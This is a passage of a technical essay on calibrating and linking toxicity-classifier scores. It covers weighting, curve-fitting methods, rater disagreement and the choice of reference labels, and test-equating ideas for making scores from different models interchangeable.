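| A's score | Comments | Toxic | Chance of selection | Sampled | Toxic in sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
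| Low | 2,000 | 100 | 1 in 20 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| High | 200 | 120 | 1 in 2 | 100 | 60 | 2 |
| Total | 2,200 | 220 | | 200 | 65 | |

Of the 2,200 comments on the platform that B scores 0.4, 220 are toxic, so a B score of 0.4 should map to 10%. In the sample, 65 of 200 such comments are toxic, which would map 0.4 to 32.5%. The sample's toxic share is too high because it overrepresents comments that A scores high, and these are more often toxic even among comments with the same B score.

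Inverse-probability weighting fixes this by counting each comment as one divided by its chance of selection. Each sampled comment with a low A score represents 20 comments on the platform, and each one with a high A score represents two. The weighted toxic share is (5 × 20 + 60 × 2) / (100 × 20 + 100 × 2) = 220/2,200, or 10%. When fitting a curve $f$ for B, the team minimises a weighted version of the usual penalty:

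$$-\sum_i w_i\left[y_i\log f(b_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-f(b_i)\big)\right]$$

where $w_i$ is the comment's weight, $b_i$ is its score from B and $y_i$ is 1 if the comment is toxic and 0 if not.

Weights make the estimate noisier. In the example, five toxic comments with a weight of 20 account for almost half the estimate, so one more or one fewer would change it noticeably. Kish's effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is about 120 here, so by this measure the 200 labels give about as precise an estimate as 120 labels from a simple random sample.

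*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to estimate how much of what Pinterest users see breaks the platform's rules. Content with a high risk score is more likely to enter the daily sample, and the weights correct for this. A small constant in the sampling formula keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. Without it, some kinds of content might never enter the sample, and no weight could make up for their absence.

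A team that knows it will calibrate both A and B can form bands from the two scores together, for example by sampling extra comments that A scores high and B scores low. With many models there would be too many combinations, so the team could form bands from the average score instead. It still needs the weights in both cases.

### Fitting the curve

The simplest method is binning. For every score in a bin, the calibrated probability is the share of labeled comments in that bin that are toxic:

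$$f(s)=\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i\in \text{bin } m} y_i$$

Other methods put more restrictions on the curve's shape. To see the difference, take an invented model and 250 labeled comments, 50 at each of five scores:

| Raw score | Toxic, out of 50 | Binning | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
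| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Binning assumes only that the toxic share is about the same throughout each bin, but it needs many labels. At a score of 0.7, 12 toxic comments out of 50 give a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.36 for the toxic share, and halving its width would take four times as many labels. The probabilities also jump at the edges of bins. If the bins here ran from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 1, a comment scored 0.79 would get a probability of 0.24 and one scored 0.81 would get 0.60.

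*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) compares plain binning with a method that fits a smooth curve and then bins its output. To reach an error of ε with B bins, plain binning needs a number of labels on the order of B + B/ε², while the combined method needs B + 1/ε². With 20 bins and an error of 0.05, these formulas give about 8,000 and 420 labels. The formulas omit constants that could change both numbers a lot, but they show how quickly the number of labels needed for plain binning grows with the number of bins.

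Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the comments by score and chooses the probabilities θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta_1\le\theta_2\le\dots\le\theta_n}\ \sum_i(\theta_i-y_i)^2$$

as *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) sets out. In the example, the toxic share drops from 0.06 at a score of 0.3 to 0.04 at 0.5, which breaks the rule, so the method pools the two groups and gives both 0.05. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as a generalisation of binning in which the data determine the edges of the bins.

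This flexibility also requires many labels, and the fit is least reliable at the ends of the curve. If the ten highest-scoring comments in the sample all happen to be toxic, isotonic regression gives every comment in that range a probability of 1. Flat steps also make linking ambiguous. If B's curve is flat between 0.3 and 0.5, a score on A can match any score in that range.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Some versions apply it directly to the raw score, as in the example of A and B. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies it to the score's log-odds instead:

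$$f(s)=\sigma(\alpha z+\beta),\qquad z=\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

When the method uses log-odds, setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves every score unchanged, so it can preserve the scores of a model that is already calibrated. The version for raw scores can't do this, because no sigmoid of s is a straight line from 0 to 1.

β can correct for the wrong base rate described in the previous section, and α for the overconfidence. In the example, the fit is α = 1.16 and β = −2.21, so the model's scores are only slightly too close to 0.5 and most of the error is a shift. Normalising scores to an even split of toxic and non-toxic comments, then using them in a forum where a tenth of the comments are toxic, would produce a shift of about this size.

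A few hundred labels can be enough for Platt scaling if they include a reasonable number of toxic comments. Platt's original version also moves the labels slightly away from 0 and 1, which helps with small samples. In about 24,000 simulated experiments, Yousef and colleagues found that no method was best overall, but this version was consistently acceptable. Platt scaling does badly when the true curve isn't S-shaped. For instance, if the probability of toxicity levels off at 0.4, a log-odds version will still give probabilities close to 1 for scores close to 1.

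Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without β:

$$f(s)=\sigma(z/T)$$

Temperature scaling needs the fewest labels because it has only one parameter, T, but it works only if a score of 0.5 already means 50%. In the example, the best temperature is about 1.75. This lowers 0.9 to 0.78, closer to the true share, but raises 0.1 to 0.22, further from it. The average gap between score and toxic share stays at 0.31.

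A spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, so it can bend where a sigmoid can't. The Bayesian version used by Vidgen and colleagues starts with a broad prior over possible curves, $p(f)$, and updates it with the labels:

$$p(f\mid\text{labels})\ \propto\ p(f)\prod_{\text{toxic}}f(s_i)\prod_{\text{not toxic}}\big(1-f(s_i)\big)$$

The result is a distribution of curves. The curves lie closer together where there are more labels, so their spread shows how far to trust each part. The method assumes that the true curve is smooth. It needs more labels than Platt scaling and takes longer to run. With few labels, the result depends heavily on the prior and on where the pieces join.

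Smooth curves generally do better in large comparisons. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth methods outperformed binning. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five methods on 21 kinds of classifier. Platt scaling lowered log-loss (the penalty described in the previous section) by 9.8% on average, but it helped in only about half the cases. Beta calibration adds a third parameter so that the two ends of the curve can bend differently. It lowered log-loss by 13.7% and helped in 67% of cases.

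In that study, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% but slightly raised the average log-loss, probably because it tends to give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The Brier score for a single wrong prediction is at most 1, while the log-loss has no upper limit when the prediction is confident and wrong.

Some strong models got worse after calibration. That may be partly because Manokhin and Grønhaug had to take the calibration data out of the training set, so the calibrated models learned from fewer examples. Calibrating a finished toxicity classifier doesn't reduce its training data. Both comparisons used tabular data, and *CalArena* also used images, so neither shows directly which method works best for online comments.

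With a few hundred to a thousand labels, Platt scaling on the log-odds is a reasonable starting point. An isotonic or binned curve plotted over the fitted curve helps check its shape. If the two clearly differ, the S shape is probably wrong and a spline is a better choice.

### Testing the curves and reporting uncertainty

A flexible curve can fit noise in its sample, so the team should test it on labels that weren't used to fit it. With 1,000 labeled comments, the team might fit the curve to 800 and calculate the Brier score on the other 200. The score from a single split is noisy, since the 200 comments may include only 20 toxic ones. Repeating the process with different splits gives a more stable estimate. If high-scoring comments are overrepresented in the sample, the test needs the same weights as the fitting. Otherwise, it measures the error on a different mix of comments from the one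 on the platform.

The curve should also get a lower Brier score than predicting the base rate for every comment. AUC can't test this, because applying an increasing curve doesn't change the AUC.

The bootstrap is the usual way to get intervals for everything at once. The team draws a new sample of the same size from its labeled comments, with replacement and within the original bands, and refits all the curves. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and reports the middle 95% of the results. To get an interval for B's equivalent of A's 0.80, it should refit both curves on the same redrawn comments each time, since both depend on the same labels. It should redraw whole comments, each with all its ratings, because five ratings of one comment are not independent. The bootstrap also works with weighted samples, for which the intervals from a Bayesian spline are no longer reliable.

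These intervals account for sampling error but not for raters misunderstanding the rubric, which could shift every curve in the same direction.

### Vidgen and colleagues' two curves

Vidgen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated most of this procedure in an early study. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to 2,620 candidates in Britain's 2017 election. They drew two samples of 1,000 of these tweets, one spread evenly over Perspective's scores and the other over the scores of Davidson and colleagues' hate speech classifier. Five trained annotators labeled the first sample and five others labeled the second. The annotators saw the tweets in random order and didn't know the scores.

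Perspective ranked its tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899, while the hate speech classifier had an AUC of 0.745. AUC measures only ranking, so a model with a high AUC can still give scores that differ greatly from the fitted probabilities. On the fitted curves, a Perspective score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2, and the hate speech classifier's curve never rose above 0.4.

The researchers fitted Perspective's curve with both a Bayesian spline and isotonic regression, and the isotonic curve stayed within the spline's interval. The interval was narrow at low scores, where nearly every tweet was harmless, and wider between about 0.5 and 0.8, where the annotators disagreed more. Adding annotations narrowed the interval, but by less as their number approached 1,000. The researchers suggest collecting further labels mainly where annotators disagree most.

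They also tested calibration on the 20% of labeled tweets they had held out, where it lowered the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.06. The raw scores were a weak baseline, because the sample was spread evenly over the scores and so averaged about 0.5, although few of the tweets were toxic. If a tenth of the held-out tweets were toxic, giving each a probability of 0.1 would already have lowered the Brier score to 0.09. Most of the gain may therefore have come from no longer overestimating toxicity everywhere.

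That correction still matters. One of the candidates, Ivan Lewis, received about 3,700 tweets, of which two scored above 0.8 on Perspective and ten scored above 0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 therefore made abuse of him look five times as common, and it also changed when the abuse seemed to happen. Vidgen and colleagues avoided the threshold by adding up calibrated probabilities, so that 50 tweets with a probability of 0.2 count as about ten toxic tweets. Adding up the raw scores would have counted far too many tweets as toxic.

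Their two curves still don't put Perspective and the hate speech classifier on one scale. The annotators of the first sample applied Perspective's published definition of toxicity, and those of the second applied Davidson and colleagues' definition of hate. A calibrated 0.2 therefore means a 20% chance of being toxic on one curve and a 20% chance of being hateful on the other. The two samples also had different tweets and annotators. For a common scale, the researchers would have needed to label a single sample under one definition and fit both curves to it, with weights for at least one of them.

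### Several models on the same comments

Wu and Resnick came closer to this, although their two models were both versions of Perspective. They drew and labeled their sample in 2021. In May 2022, they noticed that Perspective had begun giving many comments much lower scores. They treated the old and new versions as separate classifiers and fitted Platt curves for both to the same labels.

Both versions overestimated toxicity, but the new one overestimated it less, so a given score from it meant a higher probability that a comment was toxic. The researchers then used the curves to estimate the share of toxic comments each week. With raw scores, toxicity seemed to fall sharply at the changeover. With calibrated probabilities, the estimates rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter. Comments probably didn't become much less toxic that week, so calibrating both versions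 to the same labels seems to have removed most of the difference between them.

This is encouraging, but two versions of one product are an easy case. The researchers also chose the comments using the old version's scores, and the paper mentions no weights for the new version's curve. The two versions probably agreed on most comments, which would keep the resulting error small. The error could be much larger for a pair like Perspective and a guard model.

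*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares a wider range of models on the same items. For this benchmark, Hu took about 200 items from each of seven existing datasets, half of them harmful, and asked each model whether to flag them. Hu then fitted a separate temperature for each of six general-purpose language models on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Over 20 random splits, this cut expected calibration error to between roughly a third and a sixth of its original value.

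Temperature scaling did much better here than in the invented example, partly because half the items are harmful. A score of 0.5 is therefore about right for an item the model can't classify, which leaves overconfidence as the main error to correct. On a platform where 8% of comments are toxic, the same temperatures would leave the scores too high.

The correction also doesn't change which items a model flags at a threshold of 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and 92% of the harmful ones, so only about 52% of the items it flagged were harmful. Its best temperature was 9, which suitably lowers its confidence by turning a score of 0.99 into 0.62, but an item with that score is still flagged.

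A small change in the prompt can change the scores a language model gives. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset tested switched from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse. A calibration curve for a language model therefore applies only to the prompt used to fit it.

All the models in *Safety-Flag* use the same items and labels, but what the labels mean varies by dataset. They mark immoral actions in one dataset, harmful requests to a chatbot in another, and toxic statements about groups in a third. Hu keeps each dataset's definition and reports results for each separately. When the datasets are pooled to fit a temperature, a calibrated 0.7 means a 70% chance that an item breaks the rules of whichever dataset it came from. For toxicity scores, a team would need to relabel the items under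 one rubric and then refit every model's curve.

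## Whose judgements should the reference labels record?

Raters who share a rubric answer the same question, but they can still disagree. A calibrated probability is the probability of a specific event, and "the comment is toxic" doesn't fully specify one. "At least three of these five raters call it toxic" does, and so does "a randomly chosen reader calls it toxic." Changing the event changes every model's calibration curve, even if the comments, scores and ratings stay the same.

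### One comment, three targets

Suppose three women and two men rate a comment, and two of the women object to it. The reference label depends on the event:

| Event | Label |
|---|---|
| Most of the five raters object | 0 |
| A randomly chosen rater objects | 0.40 |
| A randomly chosen woman among the raters objects | 0.67 |

Three women are too few to show how women in general would react to this comment. But a calibration curve averages over many comments with similar scores, so it can still estimate how often women object at each score.

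With five randomly chosen raters, the chances that a majority object, or that at least one does, depend on the share of readers who would object:

| Readers who object | Majority of five objects | At least one of five objects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 41% |
| 20% | 6% | 67% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99% |

A team can't use this table to convert one calibration curve into another, because comments with the same score can divide readers differently. Suppose that, on average, 40% of readers object to a comment with a given score. If 40% object to every such comment, a majority of a five-reader panel will object to 32% of the comments. If nobody objects to half of them and 80% of readers object to each of the rest, a majority will object to 47%. The team should therefore save every individual rating, along with what it knows about the rater, so that it can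 fit a curve for another event later.

Some statistical methods use raters' votes to estimate the probability that a comment's true label is "toxic." Singer, Arab and colleagues tested such methods on 39 crowdsourced datasets, including one on toxicity, in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026). The share of votes tended to understate the probability that the winning label was correct, while more elaborate models of the raters tended to overstate it. These methods assume that every comment has one true label, but toxicity raters often disagree about what that label is.

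### How much raters disagree

Training doesn't remove the disagreement. The five people who labeled the tweets for Vidgen and colleagues' Perspective curve had all worked on hateful content for at least six weeks and received two more weeks of training. One labeler marked 12 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic, and another marked 103 of the same tweets. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.37. The five who labeled the other sample for hate each marked between 68 and 243 tweets as hateful, with a kappa of 0.46.

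The researchers also fitted a separate Perspective curve for each rater. Each curve's average over the sample should roughly match the share of tweets that rater called toxic, so the averages must range from about 1% to about 10%. All five curves were well below Perspective's raw scores. Perspective therefore overestimated toxicity by every rater's standards, but the size of the overestimate depends on the rater.

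Those raters were all university-educated Europeans aged 18 to 30. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a much wider group of 17,280 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic." Each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings, and those ratings were not all the same for 85% of the comments. That figure would probably be lower for ordinary comments, because the researchers oversampled the Perspective score ranges where people had disagreed most in a pilot. It also includes small differences, such as "not at all" against "slightly" toxic.

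Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each trait changed the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. They were 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was not. For someone who would otherwise call 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 1.64 raises that to 29%. Women and men did not differ significantly.

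Demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement. The researchers looked for the Perspective thresholds that best predicted which comments people didn't want to see. A single threshold for everyone was 37% accurate. Separate thresholds for demographic groups reached at most 44%, while a personal threshold for each participant averaged 68%. The 68% is probably too high, since the researchers seem to have chosen and tested each personal threshold on the same 20 ratings. Still, a curve for "women" or "religious people" is an average over people who often disagree.

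### Does disagreement make calibration pointless?

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that calibrating against a majority vote makes no sense when people genuinely disagree. Suppose a classifier always predicts the exact share of people who will choose each label. If 60% call a comment toxic, it gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6. The majority label is "toxic" for every comment with that split, so in a standard calibration test the classifier is right 100% of the time with only 60% confidence.

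The demonstration used a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human judgments for each pair of sentences. The classifier given the vote shares had an expected calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model.

The argument shows that a team must predict and test against the same event, not that calibration is impossible. The perfect predictor of vote shares is already calibrated if the event is "a randomly chosen person says toxic." If the event is a majority vote, mapping every score below 0.5 to 0 and every score above 0.5 to 1 corrects it completely. When raters disagree, an auditor must name the raters and the rule for combining their answers, because "70% likely to be toxic" is incomplete without them.

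Baan and colleagues also want the predicted share to be right for each individual text, which a calibration curve can't guarantee. When they applied temperature scaling to the ordinary model, its calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the real vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Likewise, a calibrated toxicity score of 0.4 doesn't mean 40% of readers object to the particular comment being scored. Checking that would take many ratings per comment, and most toxicity datasets have only a few.

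### How the choice of raters affects who is protected

*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) used the ratings from Kumar and colleagues' survey to study what happens when moderators come mostly from one group. Participants in the survey had also said whether each comment should be allowed or removed, or whether that depended on the context. After exclusions, the data contained 501,540 ratings that 16,221 people had given to 102,463 comments.

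On comments that divided participants, the estimated probability of asking for removal was 33% for women and 30% for men. Women didn't rate the comments as more toxic than men did, so the gap between two groups can depend on whether the rubric is about toxicity or removal.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation. In each run, they drew a pool of 20 participants with a chosen demographic make-up. For each comment that anyone in the pool had rated, they picked one of those raters at random and used that person's answer to decide whether to remove the comment. They measured how much the removals lowered average toxicity for each group of users, as rated by that group, and averaged the results over 2,000 runs.

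As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. With a pool that matched the US population, the reduction was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. With a pool that matched the gender, age and education of Reddit's moderators, who are mostly men, the reduction was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men.

A representative pool didn't protect everyone equally. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group in all four realistic pools, between 10.6% and 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users had reductions of 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for other users. Their reduction matched that of other users only when LGB people made up about 40% of the pool.

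The voting rule mattered too. Under a majority of five, LGB users needed about 70% of the pool to catch up. The table shows the reduction for women minus the reduction for men, in percentage points, under three rules:

| Rule for removal | 10% women in the pool | 90% women in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of five agree | −1.2 | +3.9 |
| At least three of five agree | −3.0 | +8.1 |
| Any one of five objects | −11.9 | +21.1 |

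Part of the effect may come from the study's design. With only about five ratings per comment, the one Black participant who rated a comment could be both the moderator who removed it and the only source of the Black group's toxicity rating. Removing comments that person disliked would then automatically look like protection for Black users. The simulations with several moderators weaken this link because a model estimates most of the decisions. But Chen and Lee adjusted that model to match the original pattern, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

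If most raters are men and each reference label is a majority vote, comments that mainly women find toxic will often be labeled "not toxic." Every model calibrated to those labels will then give such comments too low a probability of toxicity by women's standards.

### Separating the comment from the rater

A team can estimate how strict each rater is and adjust for it, instead of choosing between a strict rater and a lenient one. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) makes this adjustment for hate speech ratings. About 10,000 US crowd workers rated 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it supported genocide.

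The researchers analysed the answers with a Rasch model, a type of model that is common in educational testing. It describes how likely a rater is to choose one answer over the next milder one:

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$, and higher answers are more hateful. $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to move up to answer $k$. Questions about genocide have a high $\delta$ because few comments go that far. $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, and raters with a high $\alpha$ are less willing to give a hateful answer.

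If a yes-or-no question has δ = 0.5 and τ = 0, and a comment has θ = 1, a rater with α = −1 says yes with probability σ(1.5) = 82%, and a rater with α = 1 says yes with probability σ(−0.5) = 38%. The two will often disagree, but the model accounts for this through their severity, α, and gives the comment the same θ in both cases.

Estimating raters' severity requires them to rate some of the same comments. Otherwise, it is unclear whether a rater who rates many comments as hateful is quick to see hate or received worse comments. Each original comment therefore went to four raters, and each rater's batch of 26 comments included six from a shared reference set. Some of these reference comments received more than 1,000 ratings.

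The result is an interval scale that, unlike a calibrated toxicity score, measures how hateful a comment is. Each extra point multiplies the odds of a more hateful answer by about 2.7. An example of genocidal speech scored 2.69, a violent threat 2.55, a neutral comment −0.50 and a supportive one −2.99.

The method makes strong assumptions. All ten questions must measure one underlying quantity, and a more hateful comment must always be more likely to get a more hateful answer. Raters don't have to agree with each other, but each must be consistent. Kennedy and colleagues removed raters who gave low-quality answers, which could also exclude people who understand hate speech in an unusual but coherent way.

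The basic model also gives each rater the same severity for every comment, whoever the comment targets. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues tested this assumption on the same data in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022), using 4,276 raters who had judged both comments about Black people and comments about white people. For the median Black rater, the odds of a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when an equally hateful comment targeted Black people rather than white people. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97. Individuals varied widely within both groups, but the difference between the medians suggests that one severity per rater isn't always enough.

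A Rasch scale can serve as a common reference for several classifiers. Kennedy and colleagues used a linear fit to predict scores on their scale from Perspective's toxicity score, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the human-based scores. But converting a score on the scale to a probability still requires choosing a value for α, and in the example above, that choice gives the same comment either 82% or 38%. Using the average α makes the average rater in the pool the standard.

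### Choosing a standard

One public standard makes sense for a platform's own rules, because the rules apply to everyone, users can read and challenge them, and moderators must either leave a comment up or take it down. An audit of whether the platform follows its rules should use raters who know them well. But words such as "disrespectful" still leave room for interpretation, and if most raters belong to one group, that group's interpretation becomes the standard without anyone having chosen it.

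There is good reason to let the people a comment targets set the standard, because they may recognise slurs and hints that others miss, and they are the ones it harms. Chen and Lee's results suggest that simply matching the population may not protect them. Chen and Lee point to jury learning, in which a model predicts how different people would judge a comment and its operator chooses whose judgements count.

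But members of a targeted group disagree among themselves, and some comments target several groups or none. Someone also has to decide which groups to defer to. Sachdeva and colleagues welcome greater sensitivity when it helps marginalized people but reject it when it reinforces white supremacy, so they wouldn't give every targeted group's judgements the same weight.

Researchers and auditors can report a separate curve for each group of raters instead of settling on one standard. For example, a score of 0.7 might mean a 20% chance that a random member of the public objects and a 35% chance that a random member of the targeted group does. Readers can then see how much a conclusion depends on the raters. To compare two models, both need a curve for each group.

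This takes more labels, and the team has to recruit enough people from each group. If a group makes up 13% of the rater pool and each comment gets five random raters, about half the comments will have no rater from that group. One rating per comment from a random group member is enough to estimate how often members object at each score, but a majority vote within the group needs several ratings per comment. The team should also choose its main curve before it sees the results, because otherwise it could easily pick the one that supports what it hoped to find.

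## When can one model's score stand in for another's?

Suppose a team fits a calibration curve for each of two models, using the same raters' labels. A calibrated 0.6 then means the same probability from either model, but the models still may not be interchangeable. Model C from the first section was calibrated, yet it gave every comment the base rate and so could not distinguish toxic comments from others.

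### Two calibrated models that disagree

Take 1,000 invented comments, 100 of them toxic by the reference labels. Two calibrated models score them as follows:

| Model | Score | Comments | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper | 0.90 | 80 | 72 |
| Sharper | 0.10 | 120 | 12 |
| Sharper | 0.02 | 800 | 16 |
| Weaker | 0.60 | 50 | 30 |
| Weaker | 0.20 | 200 | 40 |
| Weaker | 0.04 | 750 | 30 |

The sharper model has an AUC of 0.90 and the weaker one 0.77. Both have an average score of 0.10, so adding up either model's probabilities gives the correct total of 100 toxic comments.

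Which of the two models is stricter depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the sharper model flags 80 comments and the weaker one 50. At 0.15, the sharper model still flags 80, but the weaker one flags 250.

The two models also flag different comments. At a threshold of 0.5, the sharper model flags 72 toxic comments and 8 harmless ones, while the weaker model flags 30 toxic comments and 20 harmless ones. Even if the two sets overlap as much as possible, the sharper model alone flags at least 42 toxic comments, and the weaker model alone flags at least 12 harmless ones.

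Both models can be calibrated and still disagree because, as Yousef and colleagues point out, calibration gives the probability that a comment is toxic given its score, which can differ from the probability given its text. In symbols, with $x$ for the text and $s$ for the score,

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid s)=\text{average of }P(\text{toxic}\mid x)\text{ over all comments scored }s$$

The 200 comments that the weaker model scores 0.20 could include some obvious insults and many harmless remarks that it doesn't distinguish. The sharper model may score the insults 0.90 and the harmless remarks 0.02.

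### What test makers require

Makers of school and admissions tests have a similar problem. They write several versions of an exam, and one version usually turns out slightly harder than another. Equating adjusts the scores for that difference so that a score from one version can replace a score from the other for any purpose. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six conditions for it. Here they are for a publisher that wants to replace Perspective with Detoxify:

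| Condition | Two versions of an exam | Perspective and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both measure the same ability | Nearly, since Detoxify learned from Jigsaw's data |
| Same conditions | Same instructions, timing and aids | Probably not for long comments, which Perspective cuts off |
| Equal and high reliability | Both are precise, and equally so | Unknown without a test on the same labeled comments |
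| Equity | Students have no reason to prefer either version | No, if one model makes more mistakes |
| Population invariance | The same conversion works for every group of students | Unknown without a test on each kind of comment |
| Symmetry | Converting a score and converting it back returns the original | Depends on the conversion method |

In testing, reliability describes how little a student's score depends on chance. This definition doesn't transfer directly to toxicity models, because a conventional classifier always gives the same comment the same score, even when that score is wrong. The closest equivalent is how well the classifier's scores separate the comments that raters call toxic from the rest.

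Equal reliability is hard to do without when comparing toxicity models, because unequal accuracy breaks the equity condition, though *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary on these conditions, calls it more of a convenience than a requirement. In the example above, the sharper model flags 72% of toxic comments and 0.9% of harmless ones, while the weaker model flags 30% and 2.2%. Abusive users would therefore prefer the weaker model, and everyone else would prefer the sharper one. Rescaling can't fix this, because no threshold on the weaker model catches 72% of the toxic comments while flagging under 1% of the harmless ones.

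Exams don't meet the standard perfectly either. The Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* describes interchangeable test forms as an ideal that test makers never fully achieve.

Population invariance is easier to measure. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, note that when two tests can't be equated, the conversion between them may differ from one population to another. They propose a measure of how much it differs. For a score $a$ on model A, let $e(a)$ be the matching score on B in the whole population and $e_g(a)$ the matching score within group $g$. Then

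$$\text{RMSD}(a)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\,[e_g(a)-e(a)]^2}}{\sigma_B}$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of the comments and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of B's scores.

Suppose model A gives high scores to swearing and model B mostly ignores it. On a gaming forum where friends swear at each other, a score of 0.8 from A corresponds to 0.3 from B. In comments under news articles, it corresponds to 0.6. Suppose also that each source supplies half the comments, the overall conversion is 0.45, and B's standard deviation is 0.25. The standardized root mean square difference (RMSD) is then 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, so the overall conversion is off by more than half a standard deviation for both sources.

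The measure weights groups by size, so it can look good even when the conversion is badly wrong for a small community. Moses cites the testing researchers Kolen and Brennan, who suggest comparing the groups' conversions directly with each other.

Symmetry rules out a method that many researchers would try first, which is to predict the new model's score from the old one by regression:

$$\hat b=\mu_B+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}(a-\mu_A)$$

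Here $\mu$ is a model's average score and $\rho$ is the correlation between models A and B. If both models have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation is 0.7, a score of 0.8 on A predicts 0.62 on B. Predicting back from 0.62 gives 0.49 on A, not 0.8, because each prediction moves the score closer to the average.

Regression is still better for estimating a single missing score. But its predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a team that applies its usual threshold to them will probably flag too few comments. Matching scores through a shared probability, as in the earlier example of A and B, avoids this problem as long as both calibration curves keep rising.

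### Concordance, a weaker kind of link

When two tests measure similar but different things, test makers can still publish a table of corresponding scores, called a concordance. The best-known one links the ACT and the SAT, the two main admissions tests for American colleges. ACT and the College Board, the tests' publishers, based the current tables on the scores of nearly 600,000 students from the class of 2017 who had taken both tests (ACT, 2018).

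Corresponding scores have the same rank among those students. A student who gets one score won't necessarily get the corresponding one, although ACT lists decisions about individuals, such as scholarship eligibility, among the uses of its tables.

The correspondence also depends on who took the tests. According to Moses, an ACT–SAT concordance differed between male and female students and between racial and ethnic groups, largely because mathematics made up 25% of the ACT total and 50% of the SAT total. Similarly, if one toxicity model gives more weight to profanity and another to attacks on groups, a concordance between them would depend on how much of each the sample contained.

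The correlation between two tests indicates whether a concordance is worth making. Using regression to predict one score from the other reduces the uncertainty, measured in standard deviations, by

$$1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Dorans has argued for a minimum correlation of 0.866, which reduces uncertainty by 50%. A correlation of 0.7 reduces it by only 29%. Moses's version of the rule measures the error of the concordance itself and has nearly the same cut-off, 0.875.

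A check like this is necessary because a concordance produces a neat table whether or not the two sets of scores are related. Even two columns of independent random numbers can be given matching distributions, even though a number in one column can't help predict the corresponding number in the other.

### Linking without labels

Several methods link two models using only their scores, which avoids the expense of human labels. Each assumes that some difference between the scores is an artifact.

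| Method | What it preserves | Real difference it can erase |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flag rates | The number of comments for moderators to review | One model finds more toxicity than the other |
| Quantile matching | The order of the comments | One set of comments is more toxic, or one model separates comments better |
| Z-scores | The order and the relative distances between scores | One set of comments has a higher average or a wider spread |
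| Standardising on a shared reference set | Changes between samples scored by the same model | One model is stricter or separates comments better |

Equal flag rates suit a moderation team that can review a fixed number of comments. In the earlier example, the sharper model flags 80 comments at a threshold of 0.5. To get 80 from the weaker model, the team would take the 50 comments it scored at 0.60 and a random 30 of those it scored at 0.20. The team would review the same number of comments but find, on average, 36 toxic ones instead of 72.

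Quantile matching equalises the flag rates at every threshold at once. Test makers call it equipercentile linking, and its formula is

$$e(a)=G^{-1}[F(a)]$$

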